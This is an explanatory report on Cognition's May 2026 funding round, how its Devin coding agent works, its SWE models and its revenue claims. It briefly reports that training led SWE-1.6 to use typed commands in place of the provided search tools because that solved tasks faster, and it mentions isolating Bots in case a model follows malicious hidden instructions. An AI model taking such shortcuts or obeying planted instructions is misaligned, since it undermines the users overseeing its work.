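# Cognition's $1 billion funding round of May 2026 and the evidence behind its claims

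## The company, the deal and the claims made with it

Cognition is a San Francisco software company that makes Devin, an AI coding agent that takes a programming task described in words and carries it out itself, including running and testing the code. On 27 May 2026, Cognition announced that it had raised more than $1 billion at a valuation of $26 billion. Cognition's *More Devins in More Places* (2026) also reported that its revenue had reached an annual rate of $492 million and that Devin accounts for 89% of the code the company's own engineers commit. Scott Wu, the chief executive, also says that Devin is not meant to replace programmers.

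The company has raised money twice more since then, most recently in December 2026, when Cognition (2026) announced a valuation of $78 billion. Cognition itself supplied nearly all the evidence that accompanied the May claims, and outsiders can check some of those claims much more fully than others.

### The company before the deal

Scott Wu, Steven Hao and Walden Yan founded Cognition in 2023. All three had won gold medals at the International Olympiad in Informatics, the world programming contest for school pupils. According to Yuan and Chen's *Cognition* (2026), a profile for the research arm of the investment firm Contrary, Wu had co-founded Lunchclub, a professional networking service, and Hao had been an engineer at Scale AI. Yan had just left Harvard after a summer working on Cursor, a code editor that now competes with Cognition's products. The profile dates the founding to November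 2023, but Cognition's *Do it all with Devin* (2026) gives 2024, perhaps because the company counts from the year it showed Devin to the public.

Cognition introduced Devin on 12 March 2024. In *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, Wu (2024) described a system with its own command line, code editor and web browser, and showed it fixing bugs, building a small website and taking a paid job from the freelance marketplace Upwork. Wu reported that Devin resolved 13.86% of the problems in a random quarter of SWE-bench, a set of real problem reports from open-source projects, without help, against 1.96% for the best earlier system. The company had about ten people at the time and offered Devin only through a waiting list. It opened sales to the public in December 2024, at $500 a month for a team.

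In July 2025 Cognition bought what remained of Windsurf, which made a code editor with an AI agent inside it. OpenAI had been negotiating to buy the whole company for up to $3 billion, but the talks collapsed, as VentureBeat's *Remaining Windsurf team and tech acquired by Cognition* reports. On 11 July Google confirmed that it had hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, and other senior research staff. Google paid $2.4 billion in compensation and licence fees. It received a non-exclusive licence to some of the technology, but no shares in the company.

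Three days later Cognition announced an agreement to buy the rest. According to Latham & Watkins (2025), the law firm that acted for Cognition, the deal included Windsurf's intellectual property, product, brand, business and people. Neither side published a price. In *The Next Chapter*, a note telling staff about the sale, Windsurf's interim chief executive, Wang, wrote: "Last week, we lost our founders and our research team." Cognition therefore acquired a working product with hundreds of thousands of daily users and about $82 million in annualised sales, but not the people who had led its research.

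The purchase gave Cognition a second kind of agent. Devin is a cloud agent, which works on its own remote machine while the user does something else. Windsurf came with a local agent, which works inside the editor on the programmer's computer. Cognition renamed the editor Devin Desktop in June 2026, a few days after the funding announcement. The distinction matters for the 89% figure, which covers only the cloud agent.

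Cognition is vulnerable because it depends on competitors for part of what it sells. Its products, like Windsurf's, run on foundation models, the large general AI models that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI build and rent out. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell their own coding agents. In June 2025, while Windsurf was still independent and OpenAI seemed about to buy it, Anthropic withdrew nearly all the model capacity it sold to Windsurf directly, with less than a week's notice. "It would be odd for us to sell Claude to OpenAI," said Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder. Relations recovered once Cognition was the buyer. Cognition calls itself an "agent lab", a company that builds agents on several suppliers' models and trains some models itself. It presents this arrangement as a strength because customers get whichever model suits the task and the budget.

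### The terms of the May 2026 round

Lux Capital, General Catalyst and 8VC led the round. Existing shareholders also took part, including the individual investor Elad Gil, Bain Capital Ventures and Founders Fund, which is Peter Thiel's firm and Cognition's earliest large backer. Ribbit Capital, Atreides and Layer Global joined as new investors. Latham & Watkins (2025) lists Lux and 8VC as existing investors in the September 2025 round, so two of the three lead firms already owned shares that a high price would make more valuable on paper.

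A valuation in a deal like this can mean two things. The pre-money valuation is the value that the parties put on the company before the new cash arrives, and the post-money valuation is that value plus the cash. Cognition does not specify in its post which one it means. What looks like the company's press release, in Washinmura's *Cognition Raises Over $1 Billion at $26 Billion Valuation* (2026), has "post-money". On that reading, and taking the new money as exactly $1 billion, the sum is:

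$25 billion (pre-money) + $1 billion (new cash) = $26 billion (post-money)

The investors' $1 billion then buys 1/26 of the company, or about 3.8%. Everyone else's holding shrinks in proportion, so a founder with 10% before the deal has about 9.6% after it. The $26 billion valuation comes from applying the price of this small stake to every share, and no one paid that total.

Cognition said little about how it would use the money. It wrote that it was enlarging its team and had begun a programme to train its own models earlier in the year. The Next Web's *Cognition just raised $1 billion at a $26 billion valuation* also mentions a better customer experience and possibly further acquisitions. SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Cognition more than doubles valuation in new $1B+ round* (2026) mentions hiring and wider adoption. None of these plans came with a budget. Wu told Bloomberg Television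 that the round lets Cognition stay independent, which was in question that spring after SpaceX secured the right in April to buy Cursor for $60 billion.

Cognition did not publish the exact sum, the price per share or how much each investor put in. It also did not say whether all the money went to the company. In large private rounds, investors often buy some existing shares from employees and early backers along with new ones, and the sellers receive that part of the money.

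The rights attached to the new shares are also missing, and they affect how the price should be interpreted. Investors in start-ups usually receive preferred shares, which carry a liquidation preference. If the company is sold or wound up, holders of these shares have a right to get a set amount back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. Forge's *Cognition IPO*, a data page from a marketplace for shares in private companies, shows a preference of 1.0 times the money invested on a small series of Cognition shares from October 2026. That is a common term, and the May shares may well carry it too, but a later and much smaller issue is weak evidence that they do.

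Public filings might fill some of these gaps. American companies that sell shares privately often send the Securities and Exchange Commission a short notice called a Form D, which gives the amount sold. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Cognition AI Raises $1B at $26B Valuation*, a brief market report, had no confirmed Form D for this round. That means little, because some companies rely on an exemption that requires no such notice. Delaware filings are more promising. When Cognition created a new class of shares in August 2025, its filing there showed a price of $55.20 a share, against $23.10 for an earlier series, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coding assistant startup Cognition reportedly raises nearly $500M on $9.8B valuation* (2025), which cited the Wall Street Journal.

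### Earlier rounds and the total raised

Cognition's valuation had already risen fast before May 2026.

| Date | Amount raised | Valuation | Lead investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | $21 million | $350 million | Founders Fund |
| April 2024 | $175 million | about $2 billion | Founders Fund |
| March 2025 | not disclosed | $4 billion | 8VC |
| September 2025 | over $400 million | $10.2 billion | Founders Fund |
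| May 2026 | over $1 billion | $26 billion | Lux Capital, General Catalyst, 8VC |

Cognition's valuation grew to a little under 2.5 times its September level in less than nine months, from $10.2 billion post-money to $25 billion pre-money. This comparison leaves out the new round's $26 billion post-money value because the extra billion is just the cash investors put in.

Cognition's total funding is harder to establish. The Next Web puts it at more than $2.5 billion, but the disclosed rounds add up to about $1.9 billion, made up of the $896 million that Yuan and Chen count up to September 2025 and the $1 billion raised in May 2026. The least certain figure in that sum is for the March 2025 round. SiliconANGLE (2025) had only a report of "hundreds of millions of dollars", while Forge's *Startup trends 3 high tech companies land strong funding rounds* gives $320 million. Using Forge's figure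 changes the total by only $20 million.

Double counting could explain most of the difference. In August 2025 the press reported a round of nearly $500 million at $9.8 billion, and in September Cognition announced one of more than $400 million at $10.2 billion. Anyone who treats these as two separate rounds arrives at about $2.4 billion. They were probably one. The August filing in Delaware was for "Series C" shares, and Latham & Watkins (2026) use the same name for the September round. The valuations fit too, if the earlier one was pre-money: $9.8 billion plus $400 million is $10.2 billion. (Forge labels the $9.8 billion post-money, so the match is not conclusive.)

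If there was only one round, the published figures leave about $600 million unexplained. The May round, described as "over $1 billion", could have raised well over that amount, or Cognition could have sold shares at other times without announcing it.

### What Cognition claimed

The announcement and the interviews around it contained four claims. Only the valuation has outside money behind it. Professional investors agreed to buy roughly a twenty-sixth of the shares at a price that values the whole company at $26 billion, on terms that nobody outside the deal has seen.

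Cognition says its "run-rate revenue grew to $492M". Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Cognition did not explain its method in the post, but if it multiplied one month's revenue by twelve, that month brought in $41 million. A company that is growing quickly will have taken in much less than its run rate over the previous twelve months. The valuation is about 53 times Cognition's run-rate revenue.

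An example of how programmers submit work helps explain the claim about Cognition's own code. If an engineer at Cognition asks Devin to fix a fault in the billing page, Devin edits the files and saves the changes as a commit, which the project's history records under an author's name. Devin then opens a pull request, a proposal to add those changes to the project. A reviewer either merges the proposal, making the changes part of the product, or rejects it. The merge rate is the share of pull requests that are merged.

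Cognition says that "89% of code committed by our engineers is committed by Devin" and, in brackets, attributes the rest to local agents in Windsurf. Read literally, this leaves no code typed by hand. The Next Web reported a slightly different claim from Wu, that Devin now writes more than 90% of the company's code. Committing code is different from writing it, and neither figure measures how much thinking the engineers did before Devin started or how much they corrected afterwards.

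Wu also claims that Devin will not replace programmers, and the funding post ends by inviting applicants to help build "a world with many more software engineers". Two years earlier, Wu introduced Devin as a "teammate" that would free engineers for more interesting problems, in a post whose closing section was headed "Hire Devin". The Next Web drew the opposite conclusion from the company's own numbers. It argued that if Devin can really automate 90% of a company's coding, it replaces a significant part of the software engineering workforce.

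## How Devin carries out a programming task

Most public information about which steps Devin performs alone and which it leaves to people comes from Cognition's product pages, technical posts and documentation. Customers can check the billing rules against their own accounts, but Cognition is usually the only source for claims about how well a feature works.

### From a bug report to merged code

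Suppose a support worker writes in Slack, a workplace chat program, that the export button on a reports page produces an empty file. An engineer replies in the thread and tags @Devin. According to Cognition's *Meet Devin, your team's autonomous software engineer*, Devin reads the thread and starts work on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software on a remote server. Each session has its own virtual machine, which needs a current copy of the project and the software it relies on before Devin can do anything useful. In *Building an autonomous AI engineer*, an interview on the marketing site of Anthropic, a Cognition supplier, Wu says that Cognition has rebuilt its virtual machine system many times.

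Devin then has to work out what the engineer meant. It can open files, read the commit history and ask the engineer a question. Wu says that users routinely leave out context the agent needs, and that a wrong start misdirects the whole session. An empty file, for example, could come from a broken button or from a date filter that excludes every record, and one sentence from the engineer might identify the cause.

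Once it has a plan, Devin works in a loop. A foundation model receives the task and a record of what has happened so far, then produces the next action, such as opening a file or running a command. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out the action and adds the result to the record. Cognition's harness also monitors for sessions that drift from the task and redirects them. Wu says that before the current generation of models, inconsistency was the main cause of failure and quality fell as sessions grew longer.

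After the edit, Devin builds the program, opens it in a browser, clicks the export button and records a video of the result, which the engineer receives with the pull request. The video lets someone check visible behaviour without reading code, but it covers only the cases that Devin tried. If Devin tried only a small report, the video would not show that the repaired export still fails on very large ones.

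Before a person reviews the code, another agent called Devin Review can search the changes for bugs and security weaknesses. The engineer can send its findings back to Devin with one click. Since December 2024, Devin has also been able to act on comments that people write on the pull request. For quick checks inside its editor, Cognition trained a small bug-finding model called SWE-check. The company reports that SWE-check matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on internal tests and ran about ten times faster, but acknowledges that it was behind the best models on material unlike its training data.

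A reviewing agent can catch mistakes in the code, but it is less likely to catch a misunderstanding, because it may misread an ambiguous request in the same way as the agent that wrote the code. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which introduces the company's own coding test, acknowledges that models still struggle to infer what users want, respect unwritten constraints and foresee the long-term effects of their changes, "forcing human intervention". So a person usually chooses the task, answers Devin's questions and decides whether to merge. Cognition calls code review "the new bottleneck" now that generating code has become easier.

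### Large tasks and work that continues over time

Since spring 2026, Devin has been able to divide a job that is too big for one session among several "managed Devins", each on its own virtual machine, and report back on the whole job. This helps when the work splits into independent parts. For example, a company that wants to move forty small programs to a new version of the same library can run forty sessions at once. Extra agents don't help fix a fault in a single function.

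Parallel agents can also make incompatible choices. One might rename a database field while another writes code that uses the old name. A Cognition employee had publicly argued against multi-agent systems for this kind of work, but revised that view ten months later. As Cognition summarises it, the revised view is that a narrower design works, in which several agents contribute ideas but "writes stay single-threaded", meaning that only one agent changes the code. Managed Devins presumably satisfy that rule when each is the only editor of its own part of the job.

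Devin can carry information from one run to the next. A user who likes the result of a session, such as a search for outdated libraries, can tell Devin to repeat it on a schedule, and each run begins where the last one stopped. In October 2026 Cognition added a memory of how each person likes to work, which Devin uses across sessions. A daily background process, which the company calls "dreaming", improves the index to those memories. The feature seems to rely on stored notes rather than on retraining the model.

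### Agent Compute Units

Large customers pay for this work in Agent Compute Units (ACUs), at a rate that Cognition sets in each customer's order form. People on the standard plans use an included quota and then prepaid credits, but Cognition meters their usage the same way.

According to Cognition's documentation, ACU usage depends mainly on the number and complexity of the actions Devin takes, including planning, reading code, running it and using the browser. Time on the virtual machine is typically a small part of the total. While Devin waits for a reply, waits for tests to finish or copies the project at the start, it uses only the few ACUs needed to keep the machine running. An idle session pauses after five minutes by default and uses none until someone sends another message. Windows sessions use about 9% more ACUs than Linux ones.

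The wording of a request affects the bill. If the engineer in the example names the page and describes the empty file, Devin has less to search than if the engineer reports only that exports are broken. The documentation advises customers to set clear goals, keep sessions short and split big projects into separate tasks. Administrators can cap consumption for the whole account, a team or one person. Since October 2026, Cognition has offered an "Efficiency Score", which lets a company give more of its budget to engineers who use Devin efficiently.

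An ACU measures effort, so a session uses ACUs even if its pull request is rejected. Cognition's earlier definition of the unit lists what counts but gives no formula for complexity, so a customer can hardly work out the cost of a task in advance. A rise in total ACUs could mean that Devin is finishing more tasks, attempting harder ones or spending more effort on each. The budgets now cover Devin Review and the desktop editor as well as cloud sessions, so ACU totals may include more than the cloud agent's work.

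### How Cognition chooses models

Devin can run this loop on many foundation models. In its May announcement, Cognition wrote that it evaluates them on more than 100 categories of software task and designs Devin to help teams manage their spending automatically. The post did not list the categories or give results for them. Wu gave a few examples in an interview with Anthropic. One test measures how reliably a model edits a file, another measures whether it finds the files that correspond to a user's complaint, and others cover whole tasks an engineer would do.

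Because of those differences, different steps of a task can be routed to different models. For the export bug, a fast, cheap model might find the right files, a stronger one might diagnose the fault, and the cheap one might then make a one-line correction. Cognition calls one version of this Devin Fusion and uses smaller models, such as Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, as "sidekicks" in it. On its product page, Cognition promises the performance of the best models for "up to 60% less", a best-case figure that gives little indication of the average saving.

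Switching Devin to a new model takes work because Cognition tunes the instructions, tools and checks for drifting sessions to each model. Wu says that roughly 50 to 70 engineers work on this. Walden Yan, the co-founder who runs product, told Anthropic that the internal tests also check that a new model keeps the behaviour users rely on. If a new model is clearly better on all the tests, Cognition usually switches to it on the day it is released.

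### SWE-1.6 and its successors

Cognition also trains its own models. The current one at the time of the May round was SWE-1.6, which came out on 7 April 2026 and became the most used model in Windsurf. SWE-1.6 shares a pre-trained model with its predecessor, SWE-1.5, according to *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026). Cognition says in *Introducing SWE-1.5* (2025) that SWE-1.5 had hundreds of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The company described its starting point as a "leading open-source base model" but did not name it, as Willison noted in a blog post also titled *Introducing SWE-1.5*.

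Cognition's contribution was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grading program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Baronio and colleagues had about a hundred times as much computing power available as for SWE-1.5, and used thousands of Nvidia chips.

A single attempt at a long programming task can take hundreds of turns, so the team had to divide the chips between two jobs that run at once. Some chips generate attempts while others update the model from finished attempts. If generation is faster, finished attempts pile up in a growing queue, and if training is faster, the training chips stand idle. The best first guess therefore makes the two take equally long:

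training chips ÷ generating chips = (1 + r) × g ÷ t

Here g is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) a generating chip writes each second, t is the number a training chip processes each second, and r is the number of new tokens the model reads for each one it writes. The factor 1 + r appears because training processes both the tokens the model reads and those it writes. If r is 1 and a chip trains on tokens four times as fast as it writes them, the ratio is 2 × 1/4, or one half, so a third of the chips should do the training.

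SWE-1.6 writes up to 950 tokens a second in Windsurf, or about 95 lines of code at roughly ten tokens a line. The speed comes largely from Cerebras, a chip company that runs the model for Cognition. Cerebras also runs two small models that search a codebase in parallel, and says they cut the time Windsurf spends gathering context from tens of seconds to a few.

Training also produced unwanted behavior. The preview version spent too long reasoning, checked its work excessively and ran some operations one after another when they could have run at the same time. It learned to search with typed commands instead of the search tools provided, because that solved tasks faster. As a result, a person using the local agent had to approve a command every 10 to 20 seconds, and complex commands made the work harder to follow. The company says the finished model had fewer of these problems, and There's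 AI For That's *SWE 1.6*, a product directory entry, repeats that claim.

Four more models had followed by the end of November. Three of them started from Kimi, a series of open-weight models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and train it further.

| Model | Released | Starting model | What Cognition changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-1.7 | July 2026 | Kimi K2.7 | Training for long tasks that run without supervision |
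| SWE-2 | September 2026 | Kimi K3 | One training run for every level of reasoning effort |
| SWE-2 Flash | November 2026 | Inkling-Small | An extra stage of training before reinforcement learning |
| SWE-2.1 | November 2026 | Kimi K3 | More training on general ability and long tasks |

Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) stress in *SWE-1.7* that Kimi K2.7 had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning before they began. The same was true of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Introducing SWE-2* (Cognition, 2026) reports that the company itself added 5 to 6 points on many tests, so much of SWE-2's measured ability came from Moonshot. The reasoning effort in the table sets how long the model works on a problem before it answers. Training all the effort levels together let users choose between a cheaper answer and a more careful one.

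SWE-2 Flash is about a tenth of the size of SWE-2 and is based on a model by Thinking Machines, an American company. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026) advertises it as "fully American", which probably matters to customers such as the US Army and Navy. SWE-2.1, introduced three weeks later, is again based on Kimi K3 (Cognition, *Introducing SWE-2.1*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *Cognition's SWE-2.1 Doubles Its Coding Benchmarks*, describes a version that runs on Cerebras chips and writes ten times faster.

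Open-weight models make Cognition less vulnerable to its suppliers. Anthropic was able to cut Windsurf's access within days in 2025 because it controlled the terms on which Windsurf used the model. Moonshot cannot remove a model that Cognition has already downloaded, although Cognition still depends on others to release the next one.

### Cloud agents, local agents and Devin Desktop

An engineer who wants to try several versions of a page layout may prefer a local agent, because each change appears immediately in the editor. A cloud agent is more convenient for the export bug because it keeps working after the engineer closes the laptop.

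A local agent can use the files and permissions on the programmer's computer, so the programmer has less to set up. Those files may include passwords and keys to other systems. A cloud agent runs on a separate machine and cannot reach them unless someone supplies them.

Cognition renamed its Windsurf editor Devin Desktop on 2 June. *Windsurf is now Devin Desktop* (2026) explains that Windsurf and Devin began as separate products, but many engineers now run several agents from both at once. The editor's main screen became a board that shows every local and cloud agent as a card, with shared spaces where agents can use the same files and context. Devin Desktop also accepts rival agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Agent. Devin Local, a rewritten local agent, replaced Windsurf's Cascade, and Cognition says it uses up to 30% fewer tokens. The change was also partly about branding,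 as Cognition's *Devin Desktop FAQ* describes the same editor with the same features, "unified under the Devin brand".

Engineers can now start a session in the terminal on their own computer and move it to the cloud when it becomes too large. Since June, the name "Devin" has also covered agents that run locally, so later figures for "Devin sessions" may include work that the May figures left out.

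### Work that starts without a request

A person started the work in the export example, but during the summer and autumn of 2026 Cognition put more emphasis on tasks triggered by events. A customer can set up an automation so that a new entry in a bug tracker, a failed test or an alert from a live system starts a session without anyone opening a chat.

*Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Devin investigates alerts first. At Reducto, one of the customers, the post says Devin often fixes medium-severity problems or opens and tests a pull request before it calls an engineer. The post acknowledges that earlier agents settled on an explanation too soon and tried to write large changes when returning to the previous version of the software would have stopped the damage.

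Devin Bots, which Cognition launched on 17 November 2026, take on a whole area of a company's software for days or weeks. *Cognition launches Devin Bots to compete with OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet* (Shao, 2026) gives the example of an Android version of an iPhone app. The Bot divides up the work, assigns the parts to Devins and keeps updating the Android app as the iPhone version changes. A Bot appears in Slack as a member of the team, retains context for weeks and contacts people when it needs a decision. It chooses different models for planning, design and routine code, within a budget the customer sets.

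Bots make it less certain that a person approves each change. Administrators decide which projects and tools a Bot can reach, and the customer must also decide which changes the Bot may make without approval. Cognition runs Bots on separate cloud computers and limits their network connections, partly in case a model follows malicious instructions hidden in something it reads. In December Cognition wrote that Bots were already "turning every bug report into a shipped fix", but it did not say how many of those fixes a person had read first. It wrote this sixteen days after the launch, too soon to tell how well a Bot maintains software over many months.

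Security work has grown alongside Bots. Devin Security 2.0, which Cognition released on 26 October 2026, scans code for weaknesses, ranks them by the risk they pose in the customer's own systems and turns them into pull requests. After urgent fixes came out for PHP and Node.js, two widely used programming systems, a free add-on from the same month found the affected projects and asked for a person's approval before changing anything. It then installed the fixed version, ran tests before and after, and opened one pull request for each project.

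Cognition says about 20% of Devin sessions now involve security work, but it has not defined what counts. Attackers can use the same skill, because a model that finds a weakness may also be able to exploit it. Cognition reports that SWE-2.1 is much better than SWE-2 at finding and exploiting weaknesses, and Faisal describes a separate edition for defensive work. Cognition cited these risks when it chose to share SWE-2 Flash's parameters only with selected companies and researchers.

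## What the revenue and usage figures show

Cognition is a private company, so it decides which revenue figures to publish and when. It released nearly all of the figures below in posts announcing a funding round. They are unaudited, and the company doesn't have to reconcile them in any filing, as Dina noted in *Cognition hit $48bn without paying a higher multiple* (2026). Most of the figures are still consistent with each other. Of the growth claims, the 13-fold rise in a year needs the most correction, because it includes revenue Cognition gained through acquisition.

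### The run-rate series

| Date | Annualised revenue | What it covers | Cognition's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 million | Devin | ARR |
| June 2025 | $73 million | Devin | ARR |
| 27 May 2026 | $492 million | Whole company | Run-rate revenue |
| 8 September 2026 | almost $900 million | Whole company | Run-rate revenue |
| 25 September 2026 | $1 billion | Whole company | Annualized revenue run rate |
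| 3 December 2026 | over $1.4 billion | Whole company | Revenue run-rate |

The first two figures come from a September 2025 post that VentureBeat quoted. Annual recurring revenue (ARR) strictly covers only contracts that renew. By May 2026 Cognition had switched to "run-rate revenue", a looser term that can also include one-off and metered spending. SiliconANGLE compared $73 million with $492 million as if both were the same measure. The two may be the same, since start-ups often use the terms interchangeably, but if Cognition widened its definition, some of the increase comes from the new definition.

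The later figures are easier to compare. Between 27 May and 8 September, a period of 104 days, the average monthly growth was:

(900 ÷ 492)^(30.4 ÷ 104) − 1 ≈ 19%

The same calculation for the 86 days to 3 December gives about 17%. The apparent slight slowdown could be due to rounding. If "almost $900 million" meant $880 million, the two rates would be about 18.5% and 18%. According to The Next Web, the company said in May that it aimed to pass $1 billion in annualised revenue later in the year. By its own count (Cognition, 2026), it did so within four months.

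### How much of the growth came with Windsurf

The 13-fold claim also comes from The Next Web, which compared $492 million with a run rate of $37 million in May 2025. The division is right, but the starting figure may be wrong. Cognition gave a figure of $73 million for June 2025, so revenue would have had to double in a month. It could have, since Devin's revenue had been growing by about 61% a month on average since the previous September, and the two figures could be almost two months apart if one dates from early May and the other from late June. But the article gives no source for the $37 million, and 37 is 73 with the digits reversed, so it could also be a copying error. Measured from the June figure, the growth is 6.7-fold in eleven months.

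Both starting figures leave out Windsurf, while the $492 million includes it. Windsurf had $82 million in annualised sales, a figure SiliconANGLE took from Wu's post about the July 2025 purchase. That was slightly more than Devin's revenue, and the two totalled about $155 million. This fits Wu's September 2025 statement, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), that the purchase "more than doubled our ARR".

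| Starting point | Annualised revenue | Growth to $492 million |
|---|---|---|
| Devin, May 2025 | $37 million | 13.3 times |
| Devin, June 2025 | $73 million | 6.7 times |
| Devin in May plus Windsurf in July | $119 million | 4.1 times |
| Devin in June plus Windsurf in July | $155 million | 3.2 times |

The last row best measures how much the combined business grew after the purchase. That growth works out to about 12% a month, which would be impressive for almost any company but is slower than the rate Cognition reported after May 2026. So growth seems to have sped up during 2026.

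Cognition has not published Windsurf's revenue for May 2026, so Devin's growth cannot be calculated separately. If Windsurf's revenue had stayed at $82 million, Devin's would have grown 5.6-fold, from $73 million to $410 million. If Windsurf's had doubled, Devin's would have grown 4.5-fold.

Windsurf was growing when Cognition bought it. Wang told staff that its enterprise revenue was doubling every quarter, which is growth of about 45% every seven weeks. Built In's *Cognition Furthers Intense Growth Momentum With $400M Raise* reports that the combined enterprise revenue rose 30% in the seven weeks after the purchase. The merged business was growing more slowly than Wang had said Windsurf was growing on its own, though still by about 18% a month.

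Buying Windsurf also helped Cognition sell Devin. Before the deal, the two companies shared fewer than 5% of their enterprise customers, so nearly every company that used Windsurf was a new prospect for Devin. If a bank that used Windsurf then started using Devin, its spending on Devin would count as Devin's growth, even though Cognition had gained the customer through the acquisition. Splitting revenue by product therefore wouldn't fully separate growth that came from the acquisition from growth that didn't.

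### Why usage grew faster than revenue

Cognition wrote in May that its enterprise usage had grown more than tenfold since the start of the year. The Chinese business news site Huxiu reported in *Cognition AI完成超10亿美元融资，估值达260亿美元* (2026) that enterprise use of Devin had grown 50% a month for six months, which compounds to about 11.4 times the starting level (1.5^6).

The two statements are close, but they cover different periods. Growth of 50% a month from 1 January to the announcement, less than five months later, gives only a sevenfold rise. A tenfold rise takes about 60% a month. Either the 50% is a rough figure, or usage grew more slowly at the end of 2025 and then accelerated. A company chart in The Decoder's *AI coding agent Devin maker Cognition more than doubles its valuation* shows weekly Devin sessions rising steeply from March 2026, which supports the second explanation.

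WinBuzzer's *Cognition Raises $1B as AI Coding Agent Devin Revenue Nears $492M* (2026) describes annualised revenue of $492 million "after six months of 50 percent month-over-month corporate growth". The 50% is not revenue growth. At that rate, annualised revenue would have been only $43 million in November 2025, far below the $155 million that Devin and Windsurf had together in July.

Much of the gap probably comes from what each figure covers. The usage figures are for enterprise customers, while the revenue figure also includes individual subscribers and everyone who pays for the desktop editor. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, says that Cognition's revenue is split between usage-based subscriptions and per-seat ones, which charge a fixed price for each user. As a hypothetical example, a company might have a run rate of $250 million, of which $20 million is usage-based.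 If usage and the revenue from it grew elevenfold while the rest stayed level, total revenue would rise to $450 million, only 1.8 times the original.

Pricing also affects how usage relates to revenue. A large customer may negotiate a lower rate as its volume grows, or pay for a block of usage in advance and then use it up faster than planned. Usage figures can also include free trials, and Cognition has not said whether its figures do.

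Gains in Devin's efficiency can also make usage grow faster than revenue. In December Cognition reported that the number of Devin pull requests merged each day had risen 95% since the September round, while the run rate rose by about 56%. It also said it had made Devin sessions "up to 40% more cost-efficient". If customers pay 40% less for the same work, they must order two-thirds more of it to keep Cognition's revenue level. The average saving is presumably smaller, because 40% is the upper limit. The gap between 95% and 56% is what one would expect if customers were getting more merged code for each dollar. The comparison is rough, because Cognition also earns revenue from seats and from work that never becomes a pull request.

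Cognition has also changed the unit in which it reports usage. It charted weekly sessions in May and monthly Agent Compute Units (the measure of effort it uses for billing) in September, then reported the growth in merged pull requests in December. Merged pull requests are the most informative of these measures because sessions and compute units also include work that the customer rejects. But a one-line correction counts as much as a new feature, and Cognition gave only the percentage increase, not the number of pull requests. The three measures cannot be combined into one series, so outsiders cannot tell whether the growth of early 2026 continued at the same pace.

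### Run rate, recurring revenue and audited revenue

Common measures of revenue can give very different figures for the same customer. Suppose a bank signs a one-year contract on 1 November for $1.2 million of seats, or $100,000 a month. It also spends $300,000 on metered work in November to clear a backlog, and $50,000 in December.

- The contracted recurring revenue is $1.2 million, because the bank has promised nothing more.
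- The run rate at the end of November is $4.8 million, which is the month's $400,000 times twelve.
- The revenue in the accounts for that calendar year is $550,000, the value of what the supplier delivered in the two months.

An auditor would check the last figure against contracts, invoices and payments. The run rate treats the November backlog as though it would recur every month, and this error can grow as a company earns more from metered work. Customers who pay by use can cut their spending the next day unless they have agreed to a minimum, while those who pay for seats usually have to wait for their contract to end. Cognition has not published how much of its revenue customers have committed to in advance.

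Rapid growth widens the gap further, and its effect can be estimated. If the run rate rises by a steady percentage, the revenue during a period is roughly:

length in years × (end − start) ÷ ln(end ÷ start)

For the 86 days to 3 December, this gives 0.236 × 500 ÷ 0.442, or about $265 million. The same method gives about $190 million for late May to early September and, starting from $155 million in July 2025, about $175 million for the six months before that. Cognition would then have earned around $630 million in the twelve months to December, less than half of the $1.4 billion run rate. The true total is probably lower if growth before May came mostly in the spring.

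Cognition has not said how it annualises its revenue, and the method also affects the figure. *Annualized Enron Rate* (Zitron, 2026), a critical essay on AI companies' finances, quotes a Financial Times account saying that Anthropic annualises the previous 28 days of usage-based revenue and adds its recurring monthly subscriptions. The essay also cites a claim that some investors in Anthropic multiplied the revenue of a single day, 31 July, by 365. For a company growing 19% a month, the single-day method gives a figure about 8% higher than the 28-day method, even if the day was typical. In September, Cognition said it had crossed $1 billion "today", which suggests that it updates its figure daily, but it could do so with either method.

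The total also depends on how a company counts sales through partners. Zitron describes how OpenAI's annualised revenue appeared as $70 billion in one report, which included the full price of sales through cloud partners, and $50 billion in another, which counted only OpenAI's share. Cognition faces the same choice for any sales through its partners. According to *Cognition funding talks value the Devin maker at $75bn* (Dina, 2026), Cognition formed an alliance with the consulting firm McKinsey in November to sell Devin to large companies. Cognition has not specified whether its run rate includes partners' shares.

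Zitron concludes that annualised run rates have no value to anyone except the company and its investors, partly because a company can pick its best period. That risk is a good reason to distrust a single figure, but his conclusion goes too far for a series like Cognition's. A favourable month might inflate one entry by 10 or 20%, but it could not turn flat revenue into a rise from $492 million to $1.4 billion in six months. The reported growth also has some support from outside the company's own posts. The Information's *Inside Cognition’s Booming Growth, High Cash Burn*, published in August 2026, reported that previously unreported data showed revenue surging at Cognition and several other companies that build products on AI models.

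It is less clear whether the revenue will last. The Information's *Cognition’s Plan to Limit Tokenmaxxing to the Most Efficient Engineers* reported in October that large companies were capping their employees' use of AI, switching to smaller models and reserving the most expensive ones for the hardest requests. Cognition sells tools that help companies save in this way, which may win it customers but reduce what each one spends. Its run rate kept growing through the autumn, so new business has so far exceeded any cuts in customers' spending.

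### Model costs, losses and large customers

Revenue measures what customers pay, but not what it costs to serve them. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the product. For a coding agent, those costs include fees for other companies' foundation models and the cost of the computers it runs on. Cognition has not published its gross margin or payments to suppliers such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

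Sacra describes Windsurf's gross margins as "materially negative", mainly because running the best models costs more than customers pay. It lists a Pro plan at $15 a month. If a subscriber on that plan used $20 of model time in a month, Windsurf's gross margin on that subscriber would be minus 33%, and signing up more people like that would increase both revenue and losses. Sacra's assessment is an outside estimate for one product under an earlier price list, so it is weak evidence about Cognition as a whole in late 2026.

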